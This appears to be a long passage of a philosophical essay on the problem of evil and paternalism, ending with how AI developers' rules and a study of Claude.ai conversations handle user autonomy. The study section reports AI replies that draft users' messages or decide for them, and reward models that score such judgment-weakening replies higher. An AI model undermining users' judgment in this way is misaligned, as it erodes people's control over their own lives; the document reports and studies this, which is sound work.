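People may not need so much distance from God. Children know that their parents exist and are still free to love or reject them. In Christian tradition, Satan rebelled even though he knew God. Even if Hick is right, his argument only justifies God in withholding rescues that people would notice. Nobody in 1348 would have noticed if God had prevented a few of the mutations that turned a much milder gut bacterium into the plague.

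### People who never get to grow

Hardship can't improve the character of a baby who dies of meningitis at two days old. The philosopher Roland Puccetti made this objection to Hick in 1967, and it also applies to adults who die suddenly of a stroke. Other people survive something terrible but are left too damaged to learn anything from it. Hick says the world offers only an *opportunity* to grow, so it is not God's fault if someone becomes bitter instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply seems wrong for people whose suffering made growth psychologically impossible.

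Hick grants that calamities sometimes produce resentment, fear and "disintegration of character". He doesn't claim that soul-making usually succeeds on earth, and concludes that the process must continue after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) says that no life will remain unperfected in the end, and that an endless good will justify any finite suffering on the way to it. In his view, everyone will share the same good, with no extra joy to compensate those who suffered more, and everyone will see that it was worth what they went through.

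He admits that memories of cruelty and shame might spoil even heaven. He suggests that forgiveness might change how people see these memories, or that the journey to heaven might be so long that people forget their earthly lives.

An endless good would outweigh ten Black Deaths as easily as one, so it can't explain why God allowed as much suffering as he did. It justifies suffering only if people could not reach it in an easier way. Stephen Maitzen says that compensation is not justification. A father who beats his daughter and then buys her toys has not shown that he had a reason to beat her. If the baby who died at two days old can reach heaven without growing up on earth, there is apparently an easier way.

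Richard Swinburne suggests that victims receive another good, that of being useful. A sick baby, for example, gives her parents and doctors the chance to show love and skill. Being useful can be a good thing, and a volunteer who catches a disease while testing a vaccine may be proud of having helped, but the baby did not volunteer. Laura Ekstrom objects that using people this way fails to respect their dignity. Eleonore Stump and others accept a *victim-centered constraint*, according to which God may let someone suffer only if that person benefits, and it is hard to see how the baby benefits from giving her doctors a chance to use their skill.

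Some writers argue instead that suffering serves a purpose because people who suffer together often become friends. The encyclopedia's example is Sarah, who becomes close to her friend José because they both have trigeminal neuralgia, a disease that causes severe facial pain. If they could have become just as close by listening to classical music, their friendship doesn't justify the pain.

### Laws that make no exceptions

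Another problem with Hick's paradise is that nobody could learn how it worked, because gravity would pull on a dropped hammer but not on a falling child. Hick thinks such a world could have no science, and that life in it would be like drifting through a dream.

Swinburne argues that people also need regular laws of nature to make serious choices. They can decide whether to build a city in an earthquake zone, and so risk thousands of lives, only if they know that earthquakes happen there. They know this because earlier earthquakes killed people. In this way, he thinks, natural evils teach us how to harm others, how to protect them, and what will happen if we don't bother.

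Mawson's reply to the cyanide example applies here too, since God could have given people this knowledge from birth. People also learn from suffering slowly and unreliably. Malaria killed people for thousands of years, and for much of that time many people thought bad air caused it. Ronald Ross didn't find the parasite in a mosquito until 1897. Even where people do learn from harm, as they learned that fire burns, they learn most of it from the first few cases.

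Van Inwagen gives the argument from regularity its most careful form in *The Problem of Evil, the Problem of Air, and the Problem of Silence* (1991). He calls a world *massively irregular* if its laws of nature fail on a huge scale. In his example, God works constant miracles to keep every animal on earth free of pain. Angels carry fawns out of forest fires, parasites dissolve inside animals, and God hides lambs from lions, which eat protein that falls from the sky instead. Van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, every world with animals like ours either contains comparable suffering or is massively irregular. He adds that, for all we know, massive irregularity is at least as bad a defect as the suffering.

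This may explain why God does not abolish pain, but not why he allows any particular plague. Van Inwagen himself says that all the miracles in the Bible were too small and too rare to make a world massively irregular. Preventing the Black Death by stopping a few mutations would have been a smaller miracle than parting the Red Sea. To explain why God didn't do it, van Inwagen has to return to his claim that God must draw an arbitrary line somewhere.

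In Part XI of the *Dialogues*, Hume's Philo had already suggested improvements that a deity could make secretly. Ships on useful errands could always meet a fair wind, good rulers could stay healthy, and "some small touches" to the infant Caligula's brain could have made him a good emperor. Philo also suggested better laws of nature, under which animals might have avoided danger because their pleasure decreased, without ever feeling pain.

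Van Inwagen thinks we have no idea whether better laws are possible, since nobody knows how to design a universe that produces living things. *Reconciling the God of Traditional Theism with the World’s Evils* (2020), a reply to Sterba, also combines free will and soul-making with the regularities that evolution needs. It would be rash to claim that we could have designed better laws of physics. But the pain of terminal bone cancer doesn't warn patients of anything they can avoid, and it is hard to believe that evolution, science, or courage would have been impossible if this pain had faded once it stopped being useful.

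### Lives that suffering ruins

Marilyn Adams thought most theodicies went wrong by starting with mild evils and hoping to work up to the worst. Her category of horrendous evils includes torture that aims to destroy the victim's personality, but also a father accidentally running over his own child. Vitale explains in *Non-Identity Theodicy* (2020) that Adams thought such evils threaten a person's ability to find any meaning in life. Which evils are horrendous varies from person to person, because some people can bear what crushes others.

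Adams objects to theodicies that appeal to a greater good mainly because the good may not go to the person who suffers. She argues that God is supposed to love each person, not just to produce a good world. She therefore rejects the comparison some philosophers make between evils and ugly brown blotches that make a painting more beautiful as a whole, since it overlooks the person whose life is in ruins. She also doesn't think God can shift the blame onto human beings, because people can cause far more suffering than they can imagine and so can't be fully responsible for it. Blaming them alone would be like blaming a toddler for getting run over after his mother left him to play beside a busy road.

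Adams's own answer is that God makes victims' lives good in spite of the horrors. She thinks a relationship with God could do this, though no package of created goods could. Christians, for example, might come to see their suffering as something they shared with Christ on the cross. Adams doesn't claim to know why God allowed the suffering, and she thinks it futile to look for a sufficient reason. She also denies that God owes us a reason, because she thinks God is so much greater than we are that he has no more duties to us than we have to ladybugs.

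Vitale thinks Adams underestimates created goods, and mentions Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and went on to live an exemplary life. Another of his examples, which he uses to make a different point, weakens the comparison with ladybugs. If his nephew cut mice open for fun, we wouldn't need to settle whether the boy had duties to mice to tell that he didn't love them. Similarly, a God who loves people has a reason to protect them even if he owes them nothing.

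Adams gives believers some hope for the victims, which most theodicies don't. But a being that can heal a ruined life can usually also prevent the ruin, and she doesn't explain why it shouldn't. Her answer also wouldn't help an older civilization, which could not offer its victims a relationship with an infinite God.

### Ivan's refusal

Ivan Karamazov would reject even a perfect ending if it required children to suffer. In the chapter "Rebellion" he tells his brother Alyosha stories of cruelty to children that he has collected from newspapers and other sources. In one, educated parents beat their five-year-old daughter, smear her face with excrement and lock her in a freezing outhouse all night, where she prays to "dear God" for help. Ivan talks only about children because adults have at least done something wrong themselves.

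Ivan grants that there may one day be a harmony in which everyone understands why all this had to happen, and that the serf boy's mother may even embrace the master whose dogs killed her son. He says she may forgive the master for her own grief, but has no right to forgive him for what her son suffered. He concludes that the harmony is not worth the tears of one tortured child, and says he is respectfully returning his ticket to it.

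Ivan already assumes that there is a greater good, so telling him about one would not change his mind. He objects to the suffering used to achieve it. The girl in the outhouse suffers for everyone's harmony, whereas a surgeon's patient suffers for her own good. Hick's heaven would partly answer this objection, since the girl would be there too, but it would not explain why she had to spend the night in the outhouse to get there.

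When God has to decide whether to open the outhouse door, the only wish the girl has expressed is her prayer for help. That is one reply to someone who might object that Ivan has no more right to refuse on her behalf than the mother has to forgive on her son's.

### A different history, different people

Vitale rejects theodicies that trade one person's ruin for a greater good, and he looks for God's reason in the people themselves. Following Leibniz and Robert Adams, he argues that a world with a different history would have contained different people. If the plague had never come to Europe, the survivors and those who died would have met different partners and had children at different times. After a few generations, nobody alive today would have been born. (Philosophers call the resulting puzzles about harm the *non-identity problem*.)

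Vitale compares God to a parent who wants particular children rather than the best children available. He says he would not trade his own son for a genetically enhanced baby who would suffer less and achieve more. His friend Naomi had a miscarriage and soon afterward had a son, who could not have existed if the earlier pregnancy had continued. She still mourned the child she had lost, but could not imagine life without her son. Vitale thinks people who wish God had made a better world are unwittingly wishing themselves out of existence. He says the question to ask is whether God wronged us by creating us in this world and offering us eternal life, when we would otherwise never have lived.

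In *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, Vitale (2012) discusses the problem that, to ensure particular people were born centuries later, God would need to control history so closely that people might lose their free will. He therefore offers a second version of the argument, in which God wants people of our *type* rather than particular individuals. People of this type could only have developed somewhere that exposed them to horrors.

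The second version avoids the problem about control but loses much of the first one's appeal, because Vitale loves his particular son, not a type of baby. The first version also has a moral problem. Many people alive today would not exist without the transatlantic slave trade, but that does not excuse it. It would not excuse even a slave trader who had foreseen his captives' descendants and wanted them to exist.

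Vitale's argument is weakest when somebody already exists and needs help. A girl cured of leukemia is still the same girl. Curing her may change who is born after her, but withholding the cure for that reason would mean letting her die so that other people can exist, and a parent who loved her would not accept that.

### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 William Rowe described a case of suffering that no known theodicy seems to explain. Lightning starts a fire in a distant forest, and a fawn lies horribly burned for days before it dies. Rowe (2006) notes in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* that fawns aren't credited with free will. Suffering presumably doesn't build their character either, and since nobody ever finds this fawn, its pain can't teach anyone about fire or move anyone to pity.

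Rowe's argument has two premises:

1. There is intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering that it could prevent without such a cost.
3. So there is no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being.

Rowe doesn't claim to have proved the first premise, since the fawn's agony may have been necessary for some good we haven't thought of. But we can't think of one, and the same is true of a great many other cases, so he considers it reasonable to believe that at least some of this suffering was pointless. He also thinks that believers with other grounds for their faith could reasonably reject his conclusion.

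Van Inwagen, who thinks God has to draw an arbitrary line, rejects the second premise. *Skeptical theists* challenge the first. They hold that if God had a reason for letting the fawn suffer, we should not expect to know it, so our failure to think of one is little evidence that there was none.

Stephen Wykstra made this reply in 1984, arguing that we may say something appears to be so only if we could reasonably expect to notice a difference if it weren't. A man who sees no elephant in his hotel room can conclude that there isn't one, but he can't rule out bacteria in the same way, because he wouldn't see them even if they were there. Wykstra thinks God's reasons for allowing suffering are more like the bacteria, and compares us to a one-month-old baby who can't understand why its parents let it suffer some pain.

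Michael Bergmann developed the position in *Skeptical Theism and Rowe's New Evidential Argument from Evil* (2001). He says we have no good reason to think that the goods we know about are representative of all possible goods. He says the same about evils and about the ways a good might require God to permit an evil. Similarly, someone who has tasted only six wines, all from one shop, should not conclude that no wine is sweet.

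Bergmann is right that a small sample is poor evidence about everything there is, but we know more about the fawn than the wine drinker knows about wine. An all-powerful being has many ways to achieve almost anything, so its hidden reason for allowing the suffering would have to be a good that *logically* requires days of agony. We can't rule out such a good, but its existence would be surprising, and more surprising the more cases like this there are.

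### Would skeptical theism stop us from helping anyone?

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003) that skeptical theism has an awkward consequence. Suppose a woman passes Singer's pond and sees the child drowning. If she can't tell whether some unknown good requires God to let the child drown, it seems she also can't tell whether she ought to pull the child out. Maitzen made a similar charge in *Skeptical Theism and Moral Obligation* (2009). If they are right, the skeptical theists' defense of God also takes away everybody's reason to rescue anyone.

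Bergmann and Michael Rea answered Almeida and Oppy in *In Defence of Sceptical Theism* (2005). They say that believers can rely on what they think God has told them to do, which includes helping people in trouble. They add that people in general ought to act on the goods and evils they have reason to expect, without first having to know every possible consequence.

The second part of this reply is convincing. A doctor who cures a boy can't know whether he will grow up to be a tyrant or to stop one. If she has no reason to think either more likely, these possibilities cancel out, and saving the boy's life remains a reason to cure him. The woman at the pond can reason the same way. For all she knows, an unknown good requires the child to drown, but an even greater one may require her to save him.

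The possibilities do not cancel out as neatly for someone who is sure that God exists. She believes that God would never let a child drown without a sufficient reason, so if she walks on and the child drowns, the death was presumably worth allowing. This makes her help seem less urgent than it would to an atheist. She can answer that God may have held back to leave the rescue to her. That gives her a good reason to wade in, but it would be a poor reason for God to let the child die if she doesn't.

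So skeptical theists don't have to stand by. They can say that the woman should save the child because of what she knows, while God may rightly leave him in the water because of what God knows. But this makes it very hard to judge God by what he does.

### Trusting a being whose reasons nobody can check

Van Inwagen's *The Problem of Evil* (2005) describes the response of faith, which holds that evil is a mystery and that we must trust God to have a good reason for it. An older civilization or the makers of a simulation could ask for the same trust. How people should respond depends on how often they would expect a kind being wiser than they are to let terrible things happen.

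Suppose people think an observer is equally likely to be kind or indifferent, and an indifferent observer would leave a drowning child in the water nine times out of ten. The table uses invented numbers to show how confident people should be that the observer is kind after seeing once whether it rescues the child.

| How often a kind observer would have a hidden reason to let a child drown | Chance that it is kind, after it lets a child drown | Chance that it is kind, after it saves a child |
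|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | About 36% | About 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, people expect a kind observer to let a child drown as often as an indifferent one would, so neither letting a child drown nor saving one changes the observer's reputation. Bergmann would probably refuse to put a number on how often God has hidden reasons. Without that number, people could not fill in the table, and the observer's conduct would give them no reason to trust or distrust it.

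People might also be unable to rely on what an advanced being told them. Erik Wielenberg argues in *Sceptical Theism and Divine Lies* (2010) that if God may have unknown reasons for allowing a child to suffer, he may also have unknown reasons for lying to us. This is a serious problem for believers who rely on God's commands or promises, because they know about those only from what they think God has said.

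Wykstra's comparison with parents suggests that a kind being that could not explain itself would still show that it cared. Rowe replied that good parents who have to let a child go through a painful treatment stay at the bedside and do everything they can to show their love. *An epistemically distant God?* similarly argues that if God's reasons are beyond us, we would expect a loving God at least to make his love clear, so that people knew there was a reason. Hick would answer that God has to keep his distance to protect our freedom, but a frightened child does not lose any freedom worth having when her mother comforts her.

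Adults sometimes trust experts whose reasons they can't follow. A patient may understand almost nothing about her operation, but other surgeons can check the plan, former patients can tell her how they are doing, and she can say no. A being far wiser than everyone else would have no peers for people to consult. It could still make testable predictions, for instance that a fever would break on the third day if people boiled their water. A good record would be some evidence of its knowledge, and of its honesty on the matters tested. But a deceiver willing to wait would build the same record, so people would be unwise to let a child drown because the being told them to.

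## May a wiser being stop people from harming themselves?

Unlike the child in Singer's pond or the people who caught the plague, some people choose danger. They smoke, climb mountains in winter, or decide during a terrible week that they want to die. If the harm falls only on the person who chooses it, an observer can't justify stepping in by weighing an attacker's freedom against a victim's, because they are the same person.

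### Mill's two reasons

John Stuart Mill, who thought a people should usually win its own freedom, took a similar view of individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Philosophers call this the *harm principle*. Under it, other people may argue or plead with a drinker, but they may not make him stop. If he drinks so much that he can't support his children, Mill would let the law punish him for that failure, but not for drinking. Mill did not apply the principle to children or to whole peoples he considered backward.

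Mill's best-known hard case, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that anyone may seize him and turn him back, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river." If the bridge is only risky, however, others should only warn him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

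A passer-by may use force to stop someone from crossing a bridge that is certain to collapse only if there is no time to warn them. An advanced being could almost always warn them in time, so its power weakens this excuse for using force.

Mill had two main reasons for leaving people alone. The first was that they know their own interests best. He thought even the most ordinary person understands his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people, and even when these are correct, it may apply them to the wrong person.

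The second reason is that choosing develops the person who chooses. Mill thought that judgment and self-control, like muscles, grow with use, and people use them only when they make choices. He adopted the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that the proper aim of human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. Mill granted that someone who lets others plan his life might stay safe and do well, but he questioned what that person would be worth as a human being.

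The first reason, Mill's claim that outsiders know less than the person they want to protect, weakens when the outsider does know better. A doctor knows more than a smoker about lungs, but less about what a cigarette means to him after a bad day. An observer that could read the smoker's mind might know both. If it did, Mill's claim would be false of it, though people would still have trouble telling whether it was wise and honest.

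The second reason still holds, because even a perfect adviser can't practice choosing on someone else's behalf. But it is a much better reason to allow mistakes people can learn from than fatal ones, since a woman who dies of an overdose at twenty can't develop any further. Mill would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. If these were the only reasons for non-interference, a wise enough being could let people choose bad careers but stop them from choosing anything that would kill them.

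### When is a choice really the person's own?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought Mill's ban was too strict. In *Paternalism* (1972), he argued that reasonable people would agree in advance to some interference, as a kind of insurance against their own weakness. His model is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering toward them, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas to release him. Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wanted to interfere, and if a method existed that didn't restrict liberty, he required them to use it.

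Joel Feinberg stayed closer to Mill. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he defended *soft paternalism*, the view that others may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is not really voluntary, or while they find out whether it is. A choice may not be voluntary because the person is misinformed, drunk, delirious or under threat. Feinberg thought that the more likely, serious and permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be, and the surer others should be that it is.

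*Hard paternalism* is the view that others may sometimes override even an informed and voluntary choice. Dworkin later used Mill's bridge to explain how it differs from soft paternalism. A soft paternalist may hold the walker back to check that he knows the bridge is unsafe, but must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even then.

Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was paternalism at all, since it protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs. But humans know far less than an advanced being would. If a choice counted as voluntary only when the chooser knew everything the being knew, no human choice would qualify, and soft paternalism would permit everything that hard paternalism does. The test has to use a human standard, such as whether the person knows the main facts and is in a fit state to think about them.

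### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She draws on psychological research showing that people make predictable mistakes, such as caring too little about the distant future and believing that bad luck happens to others. These mistakes lead them to act against their own goals. Warnings often fail to correct them, so she thinks governments should sometimes remove the bad option, for example by banning cigarettes.

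Conly doesn't want the government to choose people's goals for them. She thinks most smokers want long, healthy lives more than they want to smoke, and the evidence mostly supports her. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adults who smoke want to quit, and fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year.

Conly sets four conditions for a ban: it must serve people's own long-term goals, it must work, it must do more good than harm, and there must be no more efficient way to get the same result. These conditions restrain governments quite well. Prohibition in the 1920s, for example, enriched smugglers and did not stop Americans from drinking. But an advanced being could make every cigarette vanish at no expense and without creating a black market. Once it knew people's long-term goals, it would meet the other conditions almost automatically,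 and it could take away a second slice of cake as easily as a cigarette. The main remaining drawback would be the loss of choice, which counts under Mill's second reason and would grow with every intervention.

Many philosophers object that paternalism wrongs people even when it benefits them. Suppose a woman wants to spend her savings on opening a bakery, and her brother, who is a better judge of business, secretly blocks the bank transfer. She later admits that the bakery would have failed, but she can still complain that it was her money to lose. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist takes over a decision that properly belongs to someone else because he thinks he would decide better, and that this is disrespectful whether or not he is right. Mill seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that a sensible person's own way of living is best because it is his own.

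Conly replies that treating people as the imperfect reasoners they are doesn't insult them. A cigarette ban also applies to the legislators who pass it, so nobody is claiming to be wiser than anybody else. This is a fair answer for a democracy, but an advanced being couldn't use it, because it would be claiming superior wisdom and its own ban wouldn't restrict it in any way that mattered.

The authority objection is therefore stronger against an advanced being than against a government. But it does not rule out every rescue, because a person's authority covers only decisions that are really hers. If someone had forged the woman's signature on the transfer, for example, her brother would have helped her by interfering.

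### Four people in danger

The easy case is a misinformed walker who wants to reach the other side of a bridge and doesn't know it will collapse. Mill, Feinberg and Conly would all stop him if they couldn't warn him. They would disagree only if he heard the warning and kept walking.

An *addict* is a harder case because, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he may want both the drug and an end to the craving. If he asked a friend last week to lock the drug away, the friend who keeps it locked up is carrying out the addict's own decision, as Odysseus's crew carried out his. If he never asked, the answer under soft paternalism is less certain, since a craving makes a choice less voluntary without making it involuntary. A willing addict, who knows the dangers and is happy with his life, has given nobody permission. Only hard paternalism would justify taking away his drug, and even Conly would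 first have to show that the drug kept him from reaching his own goals.

Unlike a friend, an advanced being could offer to remove an addict's craving. Accepting would give the addict more freedom of will than before. If the being removed the craving without asking, it would be altering a person's mind as the God Machine does, but without the justification of saving a potential murder victim.

Soft paternalism justifies stopping a suicidal person in a crisis. Death is permanent, so others need to be very sure the choice is voluntary before allowing it, and someone in a crisis often can't see ways out that would be obvious to them a month later. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes, so for most of them, being stopped once was enough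 to prevent suicide.

This argument permits holding someone back until the crisis passes and getting them help, but not running their life afterward. It doesn't settle what to do about a terminally ill patient who has been asking for months to die and whose doctors believe she is thinking clearly. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about her, and laws on such cases differ between countries.

One example of an *informed adult who takes a dangerous risk* is a mountaineer who knows how many people have died on her route, has trained for years, and would rather climb it than be safe. Mill and Feinberg would warn her and let her go. Conly need not stop her either, since a ban would defeat the mountaineer's own goals. But Conly might suspect that the mountaineer knows the death rate and doesn't think it applies to her.

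If an observer could foresee that the climber would fall on Thursday, the climber would be in the same position as the walker, since she wants to climb but doesn't want to fall. But telling her would probably be enough to keep her at home. The better an advanced being can predict the future, the more it can achieve just by talking to people.

### What AI developers tell their models

Companies that make AI systems already have to decide how far their models should protect people from themselves. A chatbot can't physically restrain anyone, but it can refuse a request, nag, steer a conversation, or secretly do something other than what the user asked. Anthropic set out its answer for its model in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026.

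Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term welfare, without lecturing them. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favor autonomy. They accept dependence on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also helping them find other sources of support.

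CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec has five main values, including harm minimization and human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also added principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes the spec's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI thinks this risks "paternalism or worse." The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as his actual decision.

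This is close to the authority objection, since OpenAI does not make an exception for correct predictions. The company had given a related reason in March in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", and appeals to the value of human autonomy.

Both companies make an exception for suicide. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promised users as much autonomy as was "safe and feasible", but treated requests for self-harm instructions as a direct conflict between helping the user and preventing harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its self-harm rules that October to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under the new rules, the model should acknowledge what the person feels without reinforcing false or dangerous beliefs. OpenAI also added a rule that users and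 developers can't override, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

Neither company writes about the four people above, but it is fairly clear what their rules imply.

| Person | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed walker | Volunteer information he would want | Point out what he has overlooked, and check before acting |
| Addict | Respect his choices, but consider his long-term interests | Help him reflect, then follow his latest explicit instruction |
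| Suicidal person in a crisis | Always give emergency or basic safety information, whatever the business using Claude says | Don't help with self-harm; respond with empathy and direct the person to help |
| Informed risk-taker | Lean toward autonomy | Warn her and let her decide |

Both companies are mostly soft paternalists. They differ from Mill because they still refuse to help with suicide when an adult insists that the choice is well considered, but a chatbot that can't see the person or talk to their doctor has no good way to check. OpenAI is more protective of teenagers, as Mill would have been. Since December 2025 it has told its models to refuse to take part in dangerous activities with users aged 13 to 17, and to encourage those users to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a real risk.

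The new Model Spec includes a modern version of the unsafe bridge. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions his severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy to the order. Ordering without mentioning the allergy would be wrong, but so would silently adding the note, because the user never told the model about his allergy and might not want it shared. Since the model has time to ask, it should not decide for him.

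OpenAI's rule for the addict is more questionable. If a user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model reminds him of his instruction. If he asks for one "even though I told you not to", the model orders it. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make the earlier instruction difficult to undo.

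He is right about cases more serious than dessert. A gambler who asks an AI agent to keep him off betting sites wants it to keep doing so when he later tells it to stop. People already bind themselves in this way. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. A permanent ban would be dangerous, because people change and may have bound themselves foolishly. But a delay that the gambler chose in advance would protect him without letting the AI decide what was good for him.

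These are statements of what the companies want, and OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the new document. The rules matter for many people. The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the same share show signs of emotional dependence. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each group.

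### Do users keep their own judgment?

An adviser can make people's decisions for them without forcing them to do anything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Using a privacy-preserving automated tool, they rated each conversation for its potential to give someone false beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

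Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which made the other problems more likely. The risks were concentrated in areas like relationships and health. Some users asked the AI for message after message to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them word for word. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

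Sharma and colleagues mostly measured what a conversation might do to someone, since they saw only single conversations and could not follow people's lives. But they found some people who had acted on what the AI told them. A few had sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI they studied.

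They also don't count losing a skill as a harm unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on their values. By this standard, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse off. Mill would probably agree about that case, but he would worry more about someone who asks permission for everyday decisions, because she is losing practice at choosing even if every answer is good.

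In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports Conly's view that what people want in the moment can be a poor guide to what they will later be glad of. It also raises a problem for her remedy, since these users wanted something else to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may consistently want to defer, which need not be bad for them. Problematic conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

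These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. The researchers tested a model that had been trained to score replies and favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to weaken the user's judgment. A company could therefore write that its AI should let people make up their own minds, but train it to do the opposite by rewarding it for answers people like.

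## How could a benevolent superintelligence help people without running their lives?

A superintelligence could shape a woman's whole life without talking to her, by arranging which jobs came up and whom she met, whereas a chatbot can weaken people's judgment only when they talk to it. Even if the superintelligence wanted only what was good for her and never forced her to do anything, she might have very little influence over how her life went.

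### Two ways to help too much

In *Free to Optimize*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) describes two ways help from a much stronger agent can go wrong. It can be so thorough that what people get no longer depends on what they choose, or so reliable that they stop trying. Human helpers rarely cause the first problem, because they can't predict or control enough. They sometimes cause the second, as when parents set up a huge trust fund and their child never makes much effort at anything.

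Yudkowsky illustrates the first problem with money. Suppose an AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that he will earn $999,750 if left alone. It gives him $250, and he earns the rest. He seems to have done almost everything himself, since 99.975 percent of the money comes from his own work. But if he were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given him the whole $1,000,000. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he is going to do, and he keeps anything he earns on top.

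If the man earns *x* dollars, the first AI leaves him with *x* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger. The second leaves him with $1,000,000 + *x*.

| What he earns himself | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Earning $999,750 instead of nothing makes the man $999,750 richer with the second AI, but makes no difference to his total with the first. So although the second AI gives him 4,000 times as much, it interferes less with his control over how much he ends up with.

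Someone could object that once the first AI has handed over the $250, the rest is up to the man, because if he then stays in bed he will have only $250. Yudkowsky replies with Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. Some philosophers would take both boxes, since the $1,000,000 is already there or it isn't. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because people who do that find it full. He applies the same reasoning to the man, who would have received $1,000,000 if he had been the sort of person to stay in bed.

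The argument doesn't need Newcomb's problem. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, we can ask what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard. This helps with a puzzle Yudkowsky raises about a third AI, which gives the man $1,000,000 because it wants him to end up with *exactly* $1,999,750. It does the same thing as the second AI, but it would have given him more if he had worked less, so his effort makes no difference to how much he ends up with.

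Governments face a similar choice when they support people's incomes. If a benefit tops everyone up to a fixed income, a poor worker who earns an extra dollar below that level loses a dollar of the benefit. An equal payment to everyone doesn't shrink when the worker earns more.

Research on lottery winners provides some evidence on whether the larger gift would make people stop trying. The economist David Cesarini and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize. By that estimate, a gift of $1,000,000 would reduce the man's earnings by about $11,000 a year, so he would probably keep working. But a lottery prize comes once and can run out, whereas a superintelligence could always give more.

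An AI could try to keep people working by pretending it would let them fail and then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe they do. He would also rather keep people trying by changing their surroundings than by changing the people themselves.

Neither problem is a reason to leave people ill. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI found the cure. People may want their careers to be their own achievement, but very few care whether they survived malaria through their own efforts.

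### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could improve the rules by which the world works and then leave people to use them. He points out that people don't pray to gravity to ignore their airplanes. They know gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and design airplanes accordingly. The improved rules would be as stable as gravity and simple enough for people to plan around, with no "meddling gods." He thinks any other way of helping ought to be at least as good as this one, though he doesn't claim this one is the best.

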